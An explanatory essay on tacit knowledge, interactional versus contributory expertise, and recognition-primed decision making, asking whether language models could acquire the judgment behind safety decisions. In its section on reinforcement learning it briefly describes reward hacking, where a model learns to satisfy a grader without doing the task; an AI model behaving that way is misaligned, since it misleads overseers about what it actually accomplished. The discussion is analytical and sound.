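# Can language models acquire the tacit knowledge behind safety judgment?

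## What is tacit knowledge, and why might safety judgment depend on it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist who gave up a chemistry chair at Manchester in 1948 for one in social sciences (Smith 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell". Safety judgment means deciding, on incomplete evidence, whether a system is dangerous and what to do about it. People who look after dangerous systems seem to rely on tacit knowledge when they make these decisions. Whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) could acquire this knowledge depends a good deal on what kind of knowledge it is.

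In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) uses face recognition as an everyday example of tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend among a million strangers, but few can say how, and any description they give will fit many other people. British police once helped witnesses describe faces with a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which the witness chose the nearest matches. Polanyi mentions the file to show how much people take in at a glance, and adds that even the composite made from the chosen slides was only one clue among others.

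Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, attributed this to two kinds of awareness. We attend to the face as a whole, and we rely on its features without attending to them. Features we rely on in this way are hard to report, and focusing on them disrupts the performance, as when a pianist thinks about individual fingers and can no longer play. An experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary gave this account some support. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for several years before accepting it in 1960.

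Knowing a rule doesn't give someone the skill it describes. A cyclist who tips over by an angle α stays up by steering into the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody learns to ride from that formula, and most riders have never seen it. Polanyi thought the same was true of all explicit knowledge, and concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". For example, someone who has memorized a driving manual must still sit at the wheel to find out what its words refer to.

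The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar position two decades earlier without drawing on psychology. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denied that skill consists of knowing facts. Suppose a strong chess player teaches a weak one every rule, maxim and trick. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when it matters, or thinks of it but can't see how it applies to the position. Another maxim about when to use the others won't help, since he has to apply that one too, and so on without end.

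Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revived "intellectualist" camp, which holds that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that such-and-such is a way to swim. An obvious objection is that a non-swimmer can learn this fact and still be unable to swim, for example when an instructor points at someone in the pool and truly says, "that is a way in which you could swim too". Intellectualists often answer that one has to grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way, an idea that critics find obscure. The dispute matters less than it might seem for the question of what a model can learn, because both sides have to accept that someone can take in the true sentences and still lack the skill.

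### Three meanings of "tacit"

When someone says that a job takes tacit knowledge, they may mean that nobody has written the knowledge down, that the people who have it cannot state it, or that no one could state it. The difference matters for a model that has learned only from text.

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. A team might know, for example, that one particular alarm goes off every Sunday during the backup and means nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this relational tacit knowledge and sees no deep reason why it goes unsaid. People keep secrets, or they don't realize that a newcomer needs telling. A text-trained model lacks this knowledge for the same reason a new employee does, and one paragraph in the right document would give it to both.

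Recognizing a face and riding a bicycle are different, because people who can do these things cannot state what they know, however willing they are. An outsider may still be able to state it. Physics supplies a formula for cycling, and Collins has suggested that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by following it, which would make cycling "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on Collins's work, objects that a robot's success changes nothing about what the human rider knows. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish knowledge that its holder cannot state from knowledge that nobody can state.

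Experts' explanations are the wrong source for a model to learn tacit knowledge from, because they omit or misdescribe the skill. Polanyi noted that a person can ride a bicycle perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. Experts' actual decisions are a better source, since thousands of correct diagnoses may contain a pattern that no diagnostician could put into words.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that a model can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it: a rule that is not spelled out anywhere in a system but still helps to cause its behaviour. Ryle would have disliked this definition, since he dismissed talk of "implicit" rules as an evasion. Part of Budding's evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a model stored the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and changed the city to Berlin.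 The model then answered related questions to match, putting the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. But many web pages state where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment is evidence about how a model stores knowledge and does not show whether a model can learn what its human sources were unable to say.

Other knowledge may be impossible for anyone to state. Ryle's regress is one argument for this, since however many rules a manual contains, someone still has to apply them. Collins proposes collective tacit knowledge as an example, which belongs to a social group and which people acquire by taking part in its life. On his view, machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. He claims only that such knowledge resists explanation "as far as we can foresee", and allows that some future genius may prove otherwise.

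The fact that no sentence states a group's collective knowledge does not by itself show that a text-trained model can't acquire it, because human members of the group also learned it without anyone stating it. Ruling the model out requires a further premise, that people and models can acquire this knowledge only by taking part in social life, and this premise is the main point of disagreement. Collins himself accepts that outsiders can learn to talk as specialists do (interactional expertise) without being able to do the specialists' work (contributory expertise).

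The different kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to someone trying to learn them. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, and found that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone, without personal contact with people who knew how. Collins now classes a lot of that knowledge as relational, meaning that it could have been written down. For example, the electrical lead at the top of the device had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying a working design without knowing that it mattered. So even when an experienced operator insists that no document could teach the job, half a page might teach a fair part of it.

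### Two people with a decision to make

An alarm wakes an engineer at 3 a.m. The engineer is on call for a large computer service, say one that handles card payments, and the share of failed payments has tripled in ten minutes. There is a runbook, a written procedure for known alarms, with a page on what to do when the database falls behind. The engineer still has to decide:

- whether this is the fault on that page or a different one with the same symptom;
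- which graph to distrust when two of them disagree;
- whether to restart the database now, which may bring payments back and may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong;
- whether things are bad enough to wake a colleague, or to take the whole service down;
- when it is over.

Polanyi described the same gap in medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to students who have not learned to apply them at the bedside. Medicine is only an analogy for computer operations, but a close one, because both jobs involve recognising a kind of problem from signs that several kinds share. The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which describes how experts choose under pressure, begins with this recognition.

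The second person has more time and murkier evidence. A researcher at an AI company has a stack of test results for a new model and must decide whether they show that it is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, records a number of such decisions:

- Does the test still measure anything? A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.
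- Is a difference real? After an update to the software behind a virology test, two older models swapped places: Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. The company judged that the shift meant nothing.
- Whom should one believe? Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it zero.
- Does a finding carry over? The experts had mostly probed an earlier version without safeguards, and someone had to judge whether the released model shared its weaknesses.

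Anthropic does use some numerical thresholds. It treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But from this group of tests Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and it described its automated biology tests as necessary but not sufficient. In judging whether the model could replace its own researchers, Anthropic gave the most weight to the fact that staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close. Two months later, in an amended securities filing, the company said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

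None of this proves that the judgments are tacit in the strong sense, since the company published reasons for most of them. Better tests would probably reduce how much depends on judgment, but someone would still have to decide that the new tests are better. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for dangerous abilities found a hint of where this skill lies. Users who knew how to challenge the model's plans tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward.

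### How a model of 2026 takes in knowledge

Current models learn by four routes, and they differ in what they can carry.

The developer first trains the model on text, running an enormous number of passages through it and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Besides storing statements, a model can pick up a rule of grammar from sentences that follow it, even if none of them states the rule, and Budding considers the evidence for this fairly robust.

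Then people rate the model's answers. Typically a worker sees two answers and picks the better one, and further training moves the model towards the sort of answer that workers prefer. The worker doesn't have to explain the choice, just as a witness using the police slide file could choose between chins without being able to describe the face. Ratings can therefore convey knowledge that the raters can't state, but only if the raters have it. Anthropic finds workers through data-work platforms, and a crowd worker's preference between two plans for handling an outage may differ from an experienced engineer's.

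Reinforcement learning on scored tasks doesn't need anyone to demonstrate the task, as long as someone can score the result. The model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the outcome by checking, for example, whether the tests now pass, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The danger is "reward hacking", in which the model learns to satisfy the grader without doing the job. Anthropic looked for it when reviewing the model's training, and OpenAI counts changes to grading among the alignment improvements in its GPT-6 Astra. Some tasks are also easier to score than others. The engineer finds out within minutes whether payments have recovered, but a bad release decision may take months to show.

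The last route is material that someone supplies while the model works, such as the runbook, last month's incident chat, or notes on earlier attempts. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it. A model can learn a team's unwritten quirks this way as soon as somebody types them out. Anthropic tried the method on a task in which models design RNA sequences and predict how well other sequences will perform. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it was given eight reports on earlier attempts, with their scores. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports, because the models that had them also got 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice the token allowance.

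"Text-trained" therefore leaves out a good deal, and even the raw material is no longer only text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained that model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also used synthetic data from its own earlier models, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex where settings allowed, and examples of real-world knowledge work made with experienced professionals. Anyone who argues that a model cannot know something because it is not in books has to account for these sources, as well as the ratings and scored practice.

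The old label "language model" is still partly accurate. GPT-6 Astra produces text, and OpenAI used the audio and video partly through transcripts and captions. Polanyi described medical students who struggle for weeks to make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray. A transcript of their class would include what the teacher said about the X-ray but not the image itself.

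## Can someone talk like an expert without being able to do the work?

People who use language models at work often say that a model can talk like an expert but can't do an expert's job. Long before such models existed, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, called the first ability interactional expertise and the second contributory expertise. But they mean more by interactional expertise than sounding right, and they don't think anyone can get it by reading.

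### The ladder of expertise

Collins and Evans set out their levels of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). *Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, describes them as rising from knowing facts that would win a pub quiz to being able to do original research.

| Kind of knowledge | What it amounts to | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts | Hearing or reading them once |
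| Popular understanding | The gist of a subject | Serious journalism and popular books |
| Primary source knowledge | Familiarity with the research papers | Reading journals, without mixing with the people who write them |
| Interactional expertise | Discussing the field's technical problems as its members do | Years of conversation with practitioners |
| Contributory expertise | Doing the work and adding to it | Apprenticeship among practitioners |

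According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, knowing how a bishop moves is not enough to make someone a chess player. Popular understanding goes deeper but is useful only for settled science.

*Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) groups primary source knowledge, which comes from reading research papers, with the levels below it, because it takes only a general education, a library and persistence. Interactional and contributory expertise also require the specialists' tacit knowledge, which people pick up by spending time with specialists.

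Collins's favourite example of what a reader misses is a paper that Joseph Weber published in 1996. Weber had founded the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars, but by about 1975 most physicists in the field no longer believed he had detected any. The 1996 paper reported a link between his old signals and bursts of gamma rays. It looked respectable and would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but when Collins asked around the field, he found that no one else had read it.

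Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) say in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* that an outsider cannot see this from the paper itself. They ran Weber's paper through the automatic filters of arXiv, the site where physicists post papers before publication. The filters compare a new paper's vocabulary and style with those of established fields, and over one year they had flagged 88% of the physics papers that human moderators later rejected. The filters did not flag Weber's paper, or a 1978 acoustics paper that a referee had warned Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors not to cite because it dealt with a "silly polemic".

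Mistakes of this kind can kill people. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa urged members of parliament to go online and read the large literature on the dangers of AZT, a drug for HIV. Some of the papers came from scientists who had once led the field, but specialists no longer took them seriously. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that the resulting policy caused 10,000 avoidable deaths.

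The filter test is weak evidence about present-day models. The filters matched patterns of words and could not follow an argument, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that later systems may do better. A paper's poor reputation can also get into print. By August 2015 Google Scholar listed eight citations of Weber's paper, and three of them were Collins's own accounts of how everyone had ignored it. Someone who has read those accounts knows to be wary of the paper without having met a physicist, so in this case, at least, the experts' unwritten opinion could be written down.

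### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins also divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's sense of balance, depends on the body and brain. Collins says that cycling through traffic also takes collective tacit knowledge, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect of one another, and those expectations vary by place and change over time.

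The standard case of relational tacit knowledge is the TEA laser, a gas laser that British laboratories struggled to copy in the 1970s. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric", because the laser sent an electric discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, crosswise to the beam. Builders who had only the published circuit diagrams could not get it to work. The diagrams showed which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be. Wire length hardly matters in most circuits, but this laser needed a very fast discharge. A long wire slows the surge of current, which tends to make the gas spark instead of glowing evenly. A builder with only the diagram might sensibly stand a heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long wire up to the top electrode, and the laser would fail even though it matched the diagram.

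Builders who copied the layout of a working laser avoided the problem, but asking its owner was less reliable. An owner who hadn't realised that the wire's length mattered could not mention it, and some owners withheld information from rivals. Collins and Evans (2016) recall in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that scientists who felt obliged to let competitors see their lasers "were very careful about what they said". Once somebody had worked out the cause, they could pass it on in one sentence about the wire.

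Interactional expertise spans these categories. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places it between facts that people can write down and bodily skills. Someone who spends years talking with laser builders will eventually hear about the short wire, and will pick up much of the relational knowledge this way. Collins thinks they will also absorb the community's collective knowledge, such as whose results to trust, because using a language well is a social skill that involves a lot of unstated know-how. They will understand how the work is done but still won't be able to build a laser, because that takes practice.

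### The imitation game

Collins and Evans adapted Alan Turing's test for machines to check whether someone had acquired this understanding. Turing based his test on a parlour game in which a hidden man and a hidden woman answer written questions, and one pretends to be of the other sex. In the sociologists' version, a judge who belongs to some group questions a real member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. If the judge can't, the pretender has a good claim to interactional expertise.

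Collins took the test posing as a gravitational wave physicist. He had studied the field since 1972 and went to nearly all its conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s, but he could not do its calculations or help build its instruments. A physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email through a go-between. *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) quotes a question from the draft paper about whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another was whether a radio wave could mimic a gravitational wave in a detector whose end mirrors carried opposite electric charges.

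Nine other gravitational wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two took Collins for the physicist. These figures come from the first published account, an item in *Nature* that *Faking it for physicists* (2006) summarised for a news agency. Collins has given the same figures since. Retellings often exaggerate the result. According to Rivelles, seven of the nine judges chose Collins as the physicist. According to *faking versus making*, a blog post written twenty years after the trial, all but one did.

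Two wrong guesses could easily be chance, so the result rests on the seven people who couldn't decide. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that the organisers had also made things easier for the pretender. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (who supervised your PhD?) and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These choices were reasonable for a test of technical talk, but they mean the trial did not test whether a physicist could have quickly exposed Collins with an equation.

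A later and more elaborate test is better evidence, because it included people who knew some of the field but hadn't lived in it. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports the scores on eight new questions, which four gravitational wave physicists marked out of 32. Three other gravitational wave physicists averaged 27, and Collins got 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department as some of the specialists averaged only 19, barely ahead of two social scientists on 17. The astronomer who did best had relied on seminars, popular articles, and papers read for peer review and policy committees. This is roughly what primary source knowledge looks like in a clever and well-placed person, and the specialists were not much impressed. With so few people in each group the exact gaps mean little, but Collins's score was clearly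 closer to the specialists' than to the astronomers'. (Markers from outside the field saw much less difference between the groups, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose an expert.)

Collins was also wrong about one of the test questions, which was about the kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground. He was sure that the physicists had got it wrong, and investigated. He believed that the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the specialists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. Collins had missed the change because he had stopped going to the meetings. He concluded that interactional expertise fades unless a person keeps talking to the community.

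Collins could repair a technical gap like this one with a phone call, but losing touch with the people was worse. In September 2015, when the first real gravitational wave signal arrived, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20; a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. Without knowing the writer, he often could not tell how seriously to take a message. One scientist agreed with him that an argument seemed very weird, but added that it was less weird considering who had made it.

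### Does understanding need a body, or practice?

The idea of interactional expertise came out of an argument about computers. From 1967, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that could move around in the world as people do. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied by citing Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was severely disabled from birth but entirely fluent, so she must have learned what she knew mostly from conversation. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and that this was enough for her to understand the world.

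Collins argued that a community's language depends on its members' bodies and activities, but that an individual can learn the language without sharing them. A community of talking lions would not have our concept of a chair, because lions' knees don't bend the right way for sitting, but a talking lion cub brought up among people would learn to recognise chairs. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but a person who has never held a racket can learn it from players. Collins therefore agreed with Lenat that lacking a body does not prevent a machine from being intelligent, but still held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not become members of a society.

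Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment and defined his category so broadly that activists, journalists and sociologists all counted as knowing the same sort of thing.

Collins and Evans have since stated the strongest version of their view, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that someone who has learned a field's language as fully as possible, and nothing else, would match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe it, and ran imitation games with blind people to find out where it failed. Blind people were far better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind (86% to 13%, according to Collins). He attributes the difference to blind people spending their lives in conversation with the sighted, while few sighted people talk much with the blind. When a judge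 asked how accurately people can see where a tennis ball lands, one blind participant replied that tennis players are seldom in line with the line, and that not even a line judge could detect a miss of one millimetre.

This is an impressive answer from someone who has never followed a ball by eye. But the participants lost their sight early in childhood rather than being born blind, and Collins and Evans now accept that some conditions present from birth may limit what a person can learn from talk. A reviewer in American Scientist also objected to treating ordinary abilities such as colour vision as expertise. If that is right, a blind person's ability to pass as sighted may be weak evidence that a non-surgeon could pass as a surgeon. Blind people also talk with sighted people more than anyone talks with surgeons.

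Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who has studied the training of mine workers, made a different criticism of the theory with Francisco Lima. They argued that how well people understand a practice depends on whether they have been immersed in it through talk alone, through talk where the work is done, or through doing the work. They said there was no example of anyone acquiring interactional expertise purely from talk. Collins himself had toured the detectors and stood next to the equipment, so he had more than talk to learn from.

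Collins and Evans replied that seeing the work may be an efficient way to learn without being a necessary one. Their best example is TAMA, a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of its long metal tube. Collins's host in Tokyo told him that this couldn't be right, because one could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of the large American detector LIGO, and Sanders changed his mind. Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had done so himself, but this made no difference to the argument.

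The story is good evidence that someone can learn a physical fact through conversation. It is a weaker answer to Ribeiro and Lima, because Sanders already had a career in physics, which may be why one sentence was enough for him. A proper test would need someone who had learned only from talk, but such people hardly exist, since anyone who wants to learn a trade goes where the work is. Collins and Evans concede that this makes their hypothesis hard to prove or disprove. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people can learn a surprising amount about a practice through conversation, though nobody knows how much of that depends on related experience they already have.

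### Why managers and reviewers may not need to do the work

If Collins and Evans are right, a lot of important technical judgment already comes from people who couldn't do the work they judge. The manager of a large scientific project has to choose between technologies well enough to keep the scientists' respect, but usually makes no day-to-day technical contribution. Peer reviewers have rarely used the exact methods in the papers they review. Collins sat in on committees that made technical decisions, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, and saw no one calculating or experimenting. The members talked, and at most reported other people's results. Specialists within a field depend on the same ability. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions can't also do the data analysis, and has to coordinate with the analysts by talking to them.

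Collins's argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, in 2000 suggests how far someone can go in talking like an expert. Barish was about to rely on two detectors with four-kilometre arms, and they argued about whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype. Barish said it had, because the prototype had already reduced noise to the required level and the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument. It had not, but the big detectors would. Collins then asked whether this could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, but only dull, technical noise that hard work would remove.

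It was a good question, and most readers of the physics papers would not have thought of it. Collins had some help from the objections of Bob Spero, a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish. He also denied that arguing competently gave him a say in the outcome. He wrote that his own opinion had no consequences, whereas Barish had to act on his judgment and take responsibility for it.

Physics World's reviewer doubted the claim about peer review. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist could check the mathematics and would know from experience how instruments and data go wrong. Collins and Evans had justified their ban on mathematics partly by saying that many physicists do without it, but an experimenter in the field told the reviewer that mathematics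 was central to the job. The later test is some evidence against the reviewer's view, because astronomers from a neighbouring field did poorly. But it tested explanations, and a referee also has to find mistakes. Reviewing probably takes both abilities, and a panel can get them from different people.

The engineer and the researcher from the first section differ in the same way. A company deciding whether to release a model works much like one of Collins's committees, with people weighing reports of tests that others have run. Interactional expertise might be enough for much of that work. The engineer with the failing payments has to work on the system itself, and no one else is awake to do it.

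### Where language models fit

Anyone who says that models have interactional expertise has to explain how they acquired it. On Collins and Evans's account, reading alone gives a person only primary source knowledge, however much they read. A model has read far more than any person, but it has not spent years talking with experts and learning from them which papers to ignore. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models miss the spoken discussion in which experts form their views. By this standard, models do not have interactional expertise.

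Collins and Evans developed their account by studying people, and it may not hold for language models. A person doesn't become fluent in the talk of a trade just by reading, but a model might if enough of that talk is written down. The imitation game would be a fair test, provided that it included questions about which results to disregard and what had changed in the past year.

The other half of the common claim, that models lack contributory expertise, is also doubtful. Models repair programs and design RNA sequences, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. It is hard to describe this as just talking about the work. The boundary between interactional and contributory expertise was unclear even for people. Collins and Evans admit that the two concepts have had an "ambivalent and unsatisfactory relationship", and they can't say for certain which kind of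 expertise a project manager has. *faking versus making* asks a similar question about the head of a laboratory who still hires the staff and plans the research but hasn't run an experiment in ten years.

Models also pose a problem for the ladder. Collins and Evans believe that every contributory expert is also an interactional expert, because a novice has to learn the community's language to learn the craft. But a model can acquire a skill by training on scored tasks, without a community or conversation. It could therefore do part of a field's work without knowing which of the field's results its members have stopped believing.

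The distinction between the two kinds of expertise matters more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a proof is either valid or not, regardless of its author's reputation. *faking versus making* predicts that the distinction will matter more where authorities disagree and where later work can overturn a result. The people who decide whether an AI system is safe work under those conditions. For example, a test that was informative last year may be too easy for this year's models, and the people who run it are usually the first to know.

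## How do experienced people recognise danger?

The engineer dealing with the failing payments has a few minutes and nobody to consult. Since the 1980s, researchers in a field called naturalistic decision making have studied how experienced people decide under this kind of pressure, mostly by interviewing them about real emergencies.

Earlier research had compared people with an ideal decision maker, who lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters and picks the one with the highest score. Experiments repeatedly showed that people fall short of this ideal. According to Klein (2008), researchers in 1989 still didn't know how people make decisions, though they knew fairly well which methods people don't use. Training and software based on the ideal had not improved decisions in the field, where people found them cumbersome. The US Army began paying for field studies in the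 mid-1980s. The Navy became interested after the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988.

In 1989 about 30 researchers met to compare their findings on firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others. They had separately reached much the same conclusion, that experienced people rarely weigh options against each other. Instead, these people recognise the kind of situation they are in and know the usual response. Earlier studies of chess had suggested something similar. Grandmasters see promising moves almost at once, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. By one estimate, a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

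### Firefighters who didn't think they were deciding

The best-known study in the field is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Most were fires, but two were rescues and one was a gas leak. Across these incidents, the researchers identified 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else.

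In 127 of the 156 cases (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for. The researchers had expected the officers to narrow the choice to two options and compare those, but the officers compared options in only 18 cases. Eight of those came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was beyond anything the local crews had seen. In the remaining 11 of the 156 cases, the officers faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. The officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

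The officers seldom thought of a particular earlier fire. Most had been to so many house fires that the memories had merged into a general sense of how house fires go. One officer, though, saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back.

The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks. The officers mostly denied having made any decisions, so the researchers had to identify the decision points themselves and sometimes suggest the alternatives, including ones that only a foolish novice would try. They did not formally measure whether two people would code the same interview the same way. They were also studying how officers decide, not whether they decide well, and some of the incidents contained errors of judgment. Still, later studies found the same habit in other groups. *Implications of the Naturalistic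 Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) puts the share of decisions made by recognition at between 50% and 95% in studies of groups such as tank platoon leaders, design engineers and wildland firefighters.

### From recognition to action

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. It has three variants, which differ in how much thinking the person has to do besides recognising the situation.

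In a simple match, the person recognises the kind of situation and acts. They know the usual action, which cues to watch, what should happen next and which goals are realistic. One officer sent a crew with a hose into a burning house. He never considered breaking the back windows and spraying through them, which might have been faster. He gave his reason only when the interviewers pressed him: water from the back drives the fire further into the house, though it could be the right choice if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the buildings next door were in danger. A rule such as "hit the seat of the fire" leaves out the cues, expectations and goals, as well as the officer's reason and the exceptions he described.

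People diagnose a situation when they don't recognise it or when it stops behaving as expected. They usually do this by matching features, as a doctor does with a list of symptoms. If that fails, they try to build a story that explains what they are seeing. Klein cites a study of US Navy air defence in which officers matched features in 87% of 103 diagnoses and built stories in 12%. In one of these stories, an unidentified aircraft was flying an erratic course because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

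Experts sometimes act on a mismatch between what they expect and what they observe before they can explain it. A fire officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the rear. The water had less effect than it should have. He tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues explained his decision as a response to heat, noise and the effect of the water not fitting together as they normally do in a house fire.

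In the third variant, the person knows the usual action but has reason to doubt that it will work, so they imagine carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan, and if that doesn't solve it, they move on to the next most typical action. The commander of a rescue crew did this when a semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could picture the danger of turning her over. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and sent for one. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two of the options.

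The belt was too big. The woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists instead. Taking the first option that seems to work is fast, but the decision-maker may never think of a better one.

The model describes skill well only if the first option people think of is usually a decent one. Klein and others tested this by asking 16 chess players to look at four positions each and say aloud the first move they thought of. Grandmasters had judged about one in six of the legal moves in these positions worth playing, but 41 of the 64 first moves were among them. In a separate study, experts blundered on 7% or 8% of moves both at normal tournament pace and when they had about six seconds a move, while the rate for intermediate players rose from 11% to 25%.

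Klein thinks comparing options makes more sense than relying on recognition when people have plenty of time, need the best answer and not just a workable one, or have to justify the choice to others. This describes a decision to release an AI model fairly well. But analysing test results still depends on someone's sense of which results to trust, so the researcher still has to rely partly on experience.

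### Getting the cues out of experts

The fire study also produced an interview technique, the critical decision method, for identifying cues that experts use but can't simply list. The interviewer asks about a real, unusual incident, and the expert recounts it from beginning to end without interruption. They then put the events on a timeline and go back over it. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and expected, what else the expert could have done, and what a less experienced person might have missed. Going over the events more than once, from different points in time, helps people remember, as police have found with eyewitnesses.

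This gets much more specific answers than asking experts how they do their job. For example, an officer at a fire in a plastics factory had aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a novice, so he went up to check, then ordered everyone off.

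The most cited use of the method is a 1993 study of nurses by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. They interviewed 22 nurses from a newborn intensive care unit, who had an average of 13 years in the job. These nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the nurses couldn't at first say how they knew. When the interviewers took them back through particular cases, they described a range of cues and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers on a follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned the cues into a course for new nurses.

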